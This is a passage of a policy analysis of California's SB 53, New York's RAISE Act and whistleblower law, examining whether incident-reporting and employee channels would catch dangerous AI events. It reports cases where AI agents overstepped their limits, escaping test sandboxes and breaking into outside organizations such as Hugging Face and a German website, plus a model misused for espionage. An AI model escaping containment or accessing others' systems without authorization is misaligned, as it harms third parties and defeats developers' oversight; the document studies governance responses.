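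Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the statute fairly, and the limit is sensible because an ordinary phishing attack on an AI company has little to do with frontier models. But it does not explain why the state should not be told when a developer's own models attack another business. Newsom's office told the same outlet that SB 53 was designed to change with evolving threats and needs, but the law's yearly review does not cover the list of reportable incidents.

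### What a report would have added

A report on the July attack would have given California very little new information. The table shows when a report would have been due if the incident had qualified and both laws had been in force. The deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident, so the table uses three possible discovery dates.

| Assumed date of discovery | New York deadline (72 hours) | California deadline (15 days) |
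|---|---|---|
| 31 May, the latest date in the month when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity | 3 June | 15 June |
| 9 July, when the hacking began | 12 July | 24 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its test | 23 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI's public announcement came two days before New York's and two weeks before California's. Hugging Face's disclosure came even earlier. Even if OpenAI had noticed the hacking on the day it began, a report filed at California's deadline would have arrived eleven days after the attack ended.

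The report would also have contained little information, since only four short items are required. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the full account OpenAI had promised to publish would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. A confidential report might include details that a company would not publish, but CalMatters noted in 2025 that even legislators may receive copies with trade secrets redacted.

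A legal duty to report matters more for companies that would rather not disclose incidents. OpenAI announced its role after the victim had gone public, and a company whose models attack a less alert victim may not feel the same pressure to disclose. KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

The state may have missed a real warning in the earlier irregularities. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. Snow told the hearing that the company had seen similar misaligned behavior in the weeks before the attack, and that the problem remained when the agents breached an outside company. Even California's slower reporting deadline, counted from the end of May, would have fallen 24 days before the hacking began.

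It is hard to say whether those first signs would have qualified. SB 53 required a report only if the May activity involved deception that materially raised catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood Research looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, said it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

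A report in June would not have stopped the attack by itself, because Cal OES cannot order a developer to end a test. It might have helped other companies check their own systems, but SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to other parts of government and does not mention other developers. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack.

### Other intrusions in 2026

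Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. The company disclosed them on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, according to the Anadolu Agency, so it took at least three months to become public. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement, and Cal OES learned of that one from a public disclosure too. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Mission Local, but this did not become public until September. None of these events triggered California's reporting duty.

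Anthropic's cases differ from OpenAI's because, on Guru's account to legislators, the cause was human error. Guru said that Claude did not break out of a sandbox. An outside company running the tests had mistakenly left the internet connected, though Claude had been told it had no access. The organizations Claude entered had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the test. If that is right, the deception clause would not apply, even though three outside organizations suffered break-ins.

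The German case weakens the argument that voluntary disclosure makes a legal duty unnecessary. OpenAI did disclose some events without pressure from a victim. On 20 July it announced that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. But it had not disclosed the German hijacking before Reuters reported it, so the authorities could not rely on the company to report every such event.

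### Why most reporting rules wait for harm

California is not unusual in waiting for harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention, borrowing from rules in public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. The criteria form a flowchart that ends in escalating the incident, sending an alert or discarding it. They worked through ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point, and varied the details of each case to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action.

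One of the alerts shows how a near-miss rule can work. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, which work like passwords for software. Little harm had followed, but the case met the criterion for near misses, which covers narrowly averted incidents that reveal a failure affecting other systems or countries. The flowchart also requires immediate escalation, whether or not harm has occurred, for help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. The Hugging Face incident, which happened after the study, would fit the last category.

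Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria, not the statutes, on ten incidents. They drew their conclusions about existing law by comparing its wording with the problems the exercise revealed. They acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They found that most triggers in SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require confirmed harm, and that only SB 53's deception clause clearly does not. The weight-breach clause they quote counts property damage, but that wording comes from SB 53's whistleblower chapter. The reporting duty does not count property damage from a weight breach, so the gap is slightly wider than they describe.

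The EU act covers more kinds of harm than SB 53, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives its deadlines as two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents. These deadlines can be much shorter than California's, but they apply to harm that has already happened. Gomez and colleagues note a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

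Waiting for harm is a problem because a developer often sees the dangerous event but not its result. A company may know that someone has copied its model's weights but be unable to learn what the thief did with them. Gomez and colleagues argue that authorities should hear about an event before it causes harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the effect. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see how far it spreads.

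Their study identifies other events that the current duties do not cover. SB 53 treats each incident separately, so it has no way to add up small harms with the same cause. EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Under a similar rule, Anthropic might have had to treat its three break-ins as one larger event. SB 53's high numerical thresholds are clear, but they exclude moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm to some of its 10,000 victims.

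Some harms have no single incident to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies track such figures continuously and report abnormal changes. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, and such reporting would take the law well beyond the sudden disasters that SB 53 addresses.

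### The case for near-miss reporting and the case against it

Gomez and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, no binding AI rule required companies to report near misses, although there are precedents in aviation, industrial safety and banking. The Hugging Face break-in was a near miss with catastrophe. The agents harmed one company, but the same abilities could have done far more harm at a hospital or a power grid.

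The strongest evidence for such reporting is Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement, which showed that a particular kind of test could go wrong. Within days, Anthropic checked its own logs, found three break-ins it had not known about, and stopped running tests with open internet access while it built better monitoring. If OpenAI had shared its May observations as widely, Anthropic might have searched its logs weeks earlier.

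Near misses are also more frequent than disasters, so they can reveal a pattern in time to act on it. The developer usually holds the evidence and has the least reason to share it. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reports mandatory, since the people who could judge the wider danger do not see the event that caused it.

The first practical objection is that Cal OES would soon have more reports than it could read if developers passed on every suspicious action. AI models sometimes try to get around the limits of a test, and most attempts lead nowhere. Lindsay said that investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to go through billions of agent actions. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as companies monitor more activity, the staff who check the alerts have more work.

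A company that reports a break-in by its own model is also admitting to an act that might lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but does not stop the attorney general from using them, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI after the July attack. Companies that fear legal action may describe events vaguely or avoid investigating them closely. Aviation investigators address this problem by examining near misses without assigning blame. An AI law could similarly limit the use of reports as evidence, though this might protect careless companies.

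Developers might also test their models less honestly if they had to report every bad result. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to reveal what a model can do before criminals or customers find out, but such a duty would give companies a reason to run easier tests. Lindsay concluded that the industry needed safer testing, not less of it. Guru said that realistic tests sometimes require internet access, because customers' models will have it. The evaluation exception in SB 53's deception clause addresses the same concern by letting developers provoke deception in a test without having to report it.

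These objections count most against a duty to report everything that goes wrong inside a laboratory, and less against a duty to report when a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's system. Such events should be rare enough for a small office to handle, and companies can run candid tests without breaking into other people's computers. This duty would have covered the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases, but it might have missed the irregularities of May if the agents had not yet left OpenAI's systems. To get a warning that early, the state would also need reports of successful sandbox escapes, which would mean more reports for developers to file.

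### OpenAI's proposal to widen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that it was the first major AI developer to do so. In a LinkedIn post, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

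The word "could" would extend the law to dangerous conduct that has not yet caused harm. The proposal is otherwise narrow because it concerns outsiders' confidential information. It would not clearly cover an agent that deleted a company's files or took over its computers without reading anything private. It also would not cover a model that deceived its own developer but did nothing else dangerous.

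The passages quoted in the press also call for monitoring and do not mention a new duty to report. A company could watch its models closely and see them attempt a break-in without having to report it to Cal OES. Monitoring also has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion, while OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended.

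OpenAI's history gave people reason to question its motives for requesting more regulation. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*, reports one expert's view that new rules could protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors might struggle to pay for the required safeguards. The request could also improve OpenAI's standing with regulators and investors after an embarrassing failure. OpenAI said its improvements had involved "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research.

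The concern about competitors is reasonable, but legislators could address it by applying the most expensive duties only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does. A duty to report break-ins would cost a small company little. The proposal may serve OpenAI's interests and still improve the law. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI chose the proposal's scope itself, and that scope fits the one incident everyone already knew about.

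### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the incident

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) largely supports him. It would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of these were a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July attack seems to fit both, since OpenAI's sandbox failed to contain the agents and they then did something nobody had asked them to do.

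SB 1047 did not require harm or deception for an incident to be reportable. Its definition of an incident had no exception for evaluations. Some of the bill's other duties did not apply to models that a developer was using only for training or reasonable evaluation, but the reporting duty had no such limit.

The remaining uncertainty is again whether the incident increased the risk of critical harm. SB 1047 defined this as mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, along with other harms of similar gravity. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in with modest losses did not demonstrably increase the risk of harm on that scale. It could make the same argument under SB 53's deception clause, though SB 1047's bar was a little lower, because its damage threshold was half as high and it did not require the increase in risk to be material.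 SB 1047 also applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune from such a model, so it would have covered the incident only if OpenAI's models had exceeded one of those thresholds.

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report to the attorney general after learning of an incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Counting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after the public announcement. The bill's wider definition might have made more difference in May or June, when a failure of controls could have been reportable even though no outsider had been harmed. The bill would also have required audits, shutdown controls and reasonable care against critical harm. Calvin argued that mandatory audits and the other safety duties could have helped prevent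 incidents of this kind, which a reporting duty alone cannot do.

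## Who is protected for blowing the whistle, and about what?

When a developer has no duty to report a dangerous event, or wrongly decides that it has none, someone inside the company may still tell the state. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects some employees who speak up. The chapter applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but an employee's protection depends on their duties, what they believe and whom they tell.

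### Covered employees

California's SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", which it defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Coverage therefore depends on a person's responsibilities rather than their job title. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities plainly qualifies, a security engineer who guards a model's weights probably does, and an accountant does not. Coverage is less clear for many others, such as engineers who train models or run the computers used for testing, who may notice danger at work even though managing it is not their job.

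The definition covers only employees who deal with the risk of an incident, so no incident has to have happened. Accounts of SB 53 differ on whether it protects contractors, probably because an earlier text did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the amendments made by September 2025, and the final text mentions only employees, so contractors have no protection under the chapter. Former employees seem to have no protection for disclosures they make after leaving, although someone fired for an earlier disclosure can still sue over the firing.

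Legislators also narrowed who can use the company's anonymous internal channel. An early draft (California Legislature, 2025) would have opened it to any "employee", but the final law opens it only to covered employees.

### The two definitions of a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice, which explains why published accounts quote different wording. The definition in the Business and Professions Code determines what a developer must report, while the one in section 1107 of the Labor Code helps determine who is a covered employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) correctly uses the Labor Code wording to address who is covered.

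The Labor Code definition is worded almost identically to the one for the reporting duty, including the clause on a model that deceives its developer, but it is broader in two ways. It includes a breach of model weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", even when nobody is hurt. It also covers all foundation models, while the reporting duty covers only frontier models.

In practice, this slightly widens the group of covered employees. An engineer would qualify even if their only safety task were to prevent thefts of model weights that would cost money but injure no one.

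The wider definition does not by itself protect a whistleblower who reports such a theft, because the rule on disclosures does not use the term "critical safety incident". The engineer would be protected only if they reasonably believed that the theft created a danger on a catastrophic scale or that the company had broken SB 53. An engineer who wrongly thought the company had to report the theft might still be protected, since the belief need only be reasonable. The company would argue that the mistake was unreasonable because anyone could have checked the statute.

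The whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, so a covered employee may warn about a model trained with less computing power than the statutory threshold for frontier models, provided the employer is a frontier developer. Anthropic told legislators that one of the models involved in its own break-ins was not a frontier model. An employee's warning about that model could have qualified for protection, even though the reporting duty could not have applied to it.

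### What an employee may disclose, and to whom

A covered employee may disclose information if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it shows either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting. The employee does not have to prove this or be right about it.

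A warning about danger is protected only if it concerns public health or safety and involves harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The health or safety requirement may leave a gap for purely financial disasters. An employee who believed that a model was about to steal $2 billion would be warning of a catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that nobody's health or safety was at stake.

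No such scale applies to violations of SB 53. An employee may report a missing risk summary, a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or an incident the company failed to report. A large frontier developer must also comply with the safety framework it published, so departing from that framework can violate the law. Many employees will find such a violation easier to show than danger, because they can compare the company's conduct with a public document.

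SB 53 protects covered employees who take such information to California's attorney general or to federal authorities. Inside the company, it protects them when they tell a superior, or a fellow covered employee with the power to look into the problem, uncover it or fix it. Employees can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the attorney general must refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

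The list does not include journalists, state legislators, the public or Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the developers' incident reports. An employee can use Cal OES's public portal, but the chapter does not clearly protect someone who warns only Cal OES about a danger that breaks no law. Telling the attorney general is safer, and the attorney general may pass the report to an appropriate state agency, the governor, the Legislature or the federal government.

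### Contracts that silence staff

SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing a policy, or entering into a contract, that prevents covered employees from making these disclosures. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already barred any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting lawbreaking, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* shows. SB 53 also explicitly bars contracts that prevent disclosures under section 1102.5.

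*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

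SB 53 would solve only part of Kokotajlo's problem. A developer could not use a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. But the ban covers only contracts that block the protected disclosures, and Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public. An agreement that forbade public criticism but expressly allowed reports to the authorities would probably comply. It is also unclear whether the ban covers agreements people sign after leaving, because the chapter does not mention former employees.

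### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must run "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a way to send messages to someone it cannot identify. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

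Under SB 53's quarterly rule, the directors of a large developer should see each report within about three months. This could matter a good deal because safety concerns often have to pass through the managers responsible for shipping a product, and a board that hears only from those managers may not learn that staff disagree. The law does not require directors to act on a report or to tell the state about it.

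An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only disclosures made with reasonable cause, a higher standard. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore use the channel but could lack protection if the company worked out who they were. In a small evaluation team, the details of a report may be enough to identify its author.

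Every frontier developer, large or small, must also give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can display a notice in each workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can send written notice at least once a year and make sure that employees acknowledge it. A company that sends written notice has to decide which employees should receive it, and this may show staff whether their employer regards them as covered, though a court could disagree.

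### Burden of proof and remedies

A whistleblower who sues over retaliation must first show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the developer's action (a preponderance of the evidence). The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. If a developer fired an evaluator two weeks after a report and blamed poor performance, a few critical emails written after the report would probably not be enough.

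SB 53's burden-of-proof rule helps employees because an employer's motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. SB 53 might not have protected her, because such concerns do not obviously involve a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The rule helps only employees who have made a disclosure that the act protects.

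An employee may also ask the court for a temporary order before trial, for example to stop a dismissal. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals, but it does not prevent the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct.

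A successful plaintiff can recover reasonable attorney's fees. The chapter does not specify lost pay, reinstatement or damages, though it preserves remedies under other laws. SB 53's civil penalties do not cover retaliation, so enforcement depends largely on employees willing to sue.

### The attorney general's yearly report

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' disclosures. The report must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

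The report need only cover disclosures by covered employees that the attorney general has reviewed since the previous report. It need not count warnings that employees gave to federal authorities or through a company's internal channel, or reports that other employees made under section 1102.5. If a tip is anonymous, the attorney general may not be able to tell whether a covered employee sent it. A low count in the report could therefore mean that few people spoke up, or that people used other routes.

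### What California law already protected

Before SB 53, AI employees in California already had general whistleblower protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. A 2026 lawyers' guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, explains that the section applies to almost every public and private employer in the state. The section protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, or who refuse to take part in it, and it covers violations of almost any law.

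Much of SB 53's chapter repeats this older law. Both hold employers to the same clear-and-convincing standard, as the copy of the neighboring Labor Code provisions in *Section § 1101* shows. The older statute is more specific about what an employee can recover. According to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, which is based on that statute, an employer may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages.

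SB 53 mainly adds protection for warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law. This matters because few laws govern how a company trains or tests an AI model. A developer might break no rule by running a model that its own evaluators consider able to cause mass casualties, and an employee who reported this before 2026 would have had no violation to point to. The 2024 open letter criticized ordinary whistleblower laws for the same gap.

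SB 53's transparency rules also widen what employees can report under section 1102.5. The chapter expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of SB 53. Once a large developer publishes a framework that promises, for example, to test every model for hacking ability before staff use it widely, skipping that test breaks the law. Any employee who learns of the violation, including one with no safety duties, can then report it under section 1102.5.

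### New York's older and wider protection

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, as Davis Polk confirms, so people who work in New York must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to private employers in general.

Section 740 is in some ways stronger than SB 53. Under amendments that took effect in January 2022, it protects current and former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. It covers reports of any activity that the person reasonably believes violates a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic or the person to have safety duties. Sayidali and colleagues therefore treat New York as the exception among states, whose laws mostly protect only reports of legal violations.

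Section 740 protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators as well as agencies. From 2027, someone who worked in New York could therefore tell the DFS office about a near miss that the RAISE Act did not require their employer to report. The person must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful or malicious conduct, punitive damages. Section 740 does not require an anonymous internal channel or regular reports to directors, so SB 53 remains stronger on reporting inside the company.

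### Three people who see the same warning signs

Suppose three people working for a large frontier developer in San Francisco read the same test logs. The logs show that a new model can leave its sandbox and write working attacks on the control software of power stations. The model hasn't attacked anyone, but managers decide to continue the tests with the same safeguards. All three think the model could soon cause a blackout that kills more than 50 people. None knows of any law the company has broken.

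The safety evaluator is a covered employee because assessing such risks is her job. She can take her concerns to the attorney general, and the test results give her good reason to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. If the company fires her for reporting it, she can ask a court for a temporary order and make the company justify its decision. SB 53's chapter would not protect her if she gave the logs to a newspaper instead.

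The infrastructure engineer keeps the computing cluster running. If his duties include maintaining the sandbox, he can argue that he too is responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. Otherwise, SB 53 probably does not protect him, and section 1102.5 does not help because he has no illegal conduct to report. He could ask the evaluator to report what he has seen, but the chapter would not protect him for that conversation either, because it covers only disclosures made by covered employees.

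He is better protected if the developer's published framework promises to stop testing any model that can leave its sandbox. Continuing the tests would then violate SB 53, and he could report that violation to a government agency under section 1102.5. His protection therefore depends on what the company chose to promise, even though the danger is the same in both versions.

The outside contractor, who is self-employed and has been reviewing the model's code, has no protection under SB 53. Section 1102.5 protects employees, so it does not help her either, even if the company has broken its framework. If she worked for a testing firm instead, section 1102.5 would bar that firm, as her employer, from retaliating against her, but it would not clearly stop the developer from ending the firm's contract.

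The table shows which statute would protect each person and how the result would change if they worked in New York.

| | California: danger that breaks no law | California: suspected violation of SB 53 | New York: danger or violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | SB 53 | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 740 |
| Infrastructure engineer with no safety duties | Neither statute | Section 1102.5 | Section 740 |
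| Self-employed contractor | Neither statute | Neither statute | Section 740 |

### Luskin's criticisms

Luskin (2025) criticized these gaps soon after Newsom signed the bill, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. She welcomed the secure internal channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights, but argued that the law covers too few people, sets too high a bar and leaves its remedies unclear. She warned that these limits might discourage employees with reasonable concerns from coming forward.

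She objected that the law excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. Supporters can reply that safety staff are best placed to recognize a catastrophic danger, and that section 1102.5 lets other employees report violations. That reply works for an engineer whose employer has broken its framework, but not for contractors or for employees outside safety roles who see a danger that breaks no law. Uncertainty about who is covered also deters people from reporting, because they must judge their own status before they speak, and a court may disagree after they have lost their jobs.

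Her argument about the high bar is partly mistaken. The definition of critical safety incident serves to identify covered employees, but she read it as requiring serious harm before an employee could speak. Disclosures about danger can concern harm that has not happened yet. Her list of critical safety incidents also omits deception of the developer, the only kind that requires no harm. Finally, the statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, whereas she wrote that whistleblowers would have to show that it is.

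Her objection to the numerical thresholds is stronger. An employee who sees a model break into another company's systems may be sure something is badly wrong but be unable to estimate reliably whether it could kill ten people or 51. Luskin points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal financial reform law of 2010, sets no monetary threshold for protection from retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. California borrowed nearly the same phrase but tied it to catastrophic risk.

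The best argument for the threshold is that it keeps ordinary product disputes out of a law about disasters. But a protected report goes to officials in confidence and does not force a company to stop anything, so an exaggerated warning does fairly little harm. A lower threshold for employees than for companies would make sense, because the state would receive warnings it might otherwise miss and could ignore the weak ones.

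Luskin also criticized the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada as legal government conduct that still injured people. Under the exclusion, an employee who reports a danger from a lawful military use of a model may have no protection. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

Luskin noted that the chapter sets no time limit for lawsuits and does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. It does leave other remedies intact, including those of section 1102.5 and the common-law claim for dismissal that violates public policy, which she considers strong in California. But section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reports only a danger cannot rely on it. Employees therefore face the most uncertainty about what money they could recover when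 they make the disclosures that SB 53 newly protects. A court might allow the common-law claim in these cases by treating the chapter as a statement of public policy, but an employee would have to sue to find out.

The law also permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, which can keep them out of public view. Federal law restricts states' power to ban such agreements, so California could not easily have fixed this, though Congress could.

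### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close several of these gaps, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with five senators from both parties on 15 May 2025. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Grassley's office reports in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support.

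The bill would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. It would also bar companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to arbitrate disputes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the coverage of contractors to a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Either way, the later version would protect all three people in the San Francisco example.

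In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties objecting to a range of other bills that week, including one on children's online safety. Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

The defense bill offers another route, but Congress had not finished it either by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its prospects as uncertain. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, also included whistleblower protections. Its sponsors later split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

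Grassley's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new majorities are eager to investigate technology companies but that their AI policy is still unclear.

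## Have the channels been used so far?

Outsiders cannot tell whether the channels have been used. By 4 December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Cal OES did not appear to have published a count of incident reports, public tips or internal-use risk summaries, and no developer appeared to have announced filing an incident report. The number of reports may be zero, but nobody has shown that. The record is almost entirely California's because New York's reporting duty has not begun.

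### What officials and companies have disclosed

Jonathan Snow testified on 10 August that the state had learned of the summer's break-ins from public disclosures. His testimony is still the best official evidence on incident reports, but Cal OES's portal could have held reports about something else, or tips from the public.

The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes a much larger problem than the state had before. It refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This is a count of incidents, not reports, and officials could have learned of them from company announcements, the press or the attorney general's investigation of OpenAI.

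Companies also tell people about dangerous events outside the portal. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said in her opening statement at the August hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, that after finding its three break-ins the company notified the affected organizations and its partners and asked an outside group to review the events. She did not mention a report to Cal OES.

Guru also described a case from September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including government agencies, and the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic shut the operation down, told the victims, worked with the authorities and published an account. SB 53 would probably not require a company to report a similar campaign today. The government can therefore learn of serious events even if the portal receives no reports, but it then learns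 only what companies choose to share.

Journalists cannot use public-records requests to find out whether the channels have been used, because the California Legislature exempted these documents. Cal OES could still publish the number it has received at any time without revealing trade secrets. Its first annual report, due in January, should provide at least part of the answer.

### Why the risk summaries are a better test of compliance

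Incident reports are due only if an incident occurs, but summaries of risk from internal model use are due on a schedule. A large frontier developer on the default three-month schedule would have had to send Cal OES three summaries by early December. If, for illustration, five companies met the definition, the office should have received about 15.

A lower number could have innocent explanations. A developer may have chosen a slower schedule, though Cal OES should then have written notice of it. The statute also requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that made none might claim it had nothing to send. That defence would be awkward for a large developer, which must publish a framework explaining how it assesses this same risk.

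If Cal OES had received neither summaries nor notices of other schedules, legislators would have good reason to suspect that companies were ignoring the law. A lack of incident reports would not give them the same reason. But the yearly report is only required to cover incidents, so the number of summaries and notices may stay private unless legislators ask for it.

### The Assembly's hearing of 27 October

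The California State Assembly's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, an entry in the privacy committee's list of hearings, shows that the committee met on 27 October 2026 to review the law's results, only 13 months after Newsom signed it. The hearing gave legislators an obvious chance to ask whether the channels had been used. The committee had held one other outcomes review that year, on a 2021 law about charitable fundraising platforms.

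Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that committee members questioned executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said, "It isn’t acceptable just to allow these models to be put into the wild," and promised a package of new bills. Members also asked the companies to help write the new rules.

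It is unclear whether anyone gave the committee a count of reports or summaries, or resolved Bauer-Kahan's August complaint that nobody could tell whether companies were complying. The discussion was mostly about cases that the law had not required anyone to report. The hearing therefore shows that legislators were paying attention to SB 53, but not that they had received information through its channels.

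Some of the uncertainty may reflect how new the system is. Two weeks after the hearing, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California was still at the beginning of implementation. They listed how to triage incident information among the design choices the state had to make.

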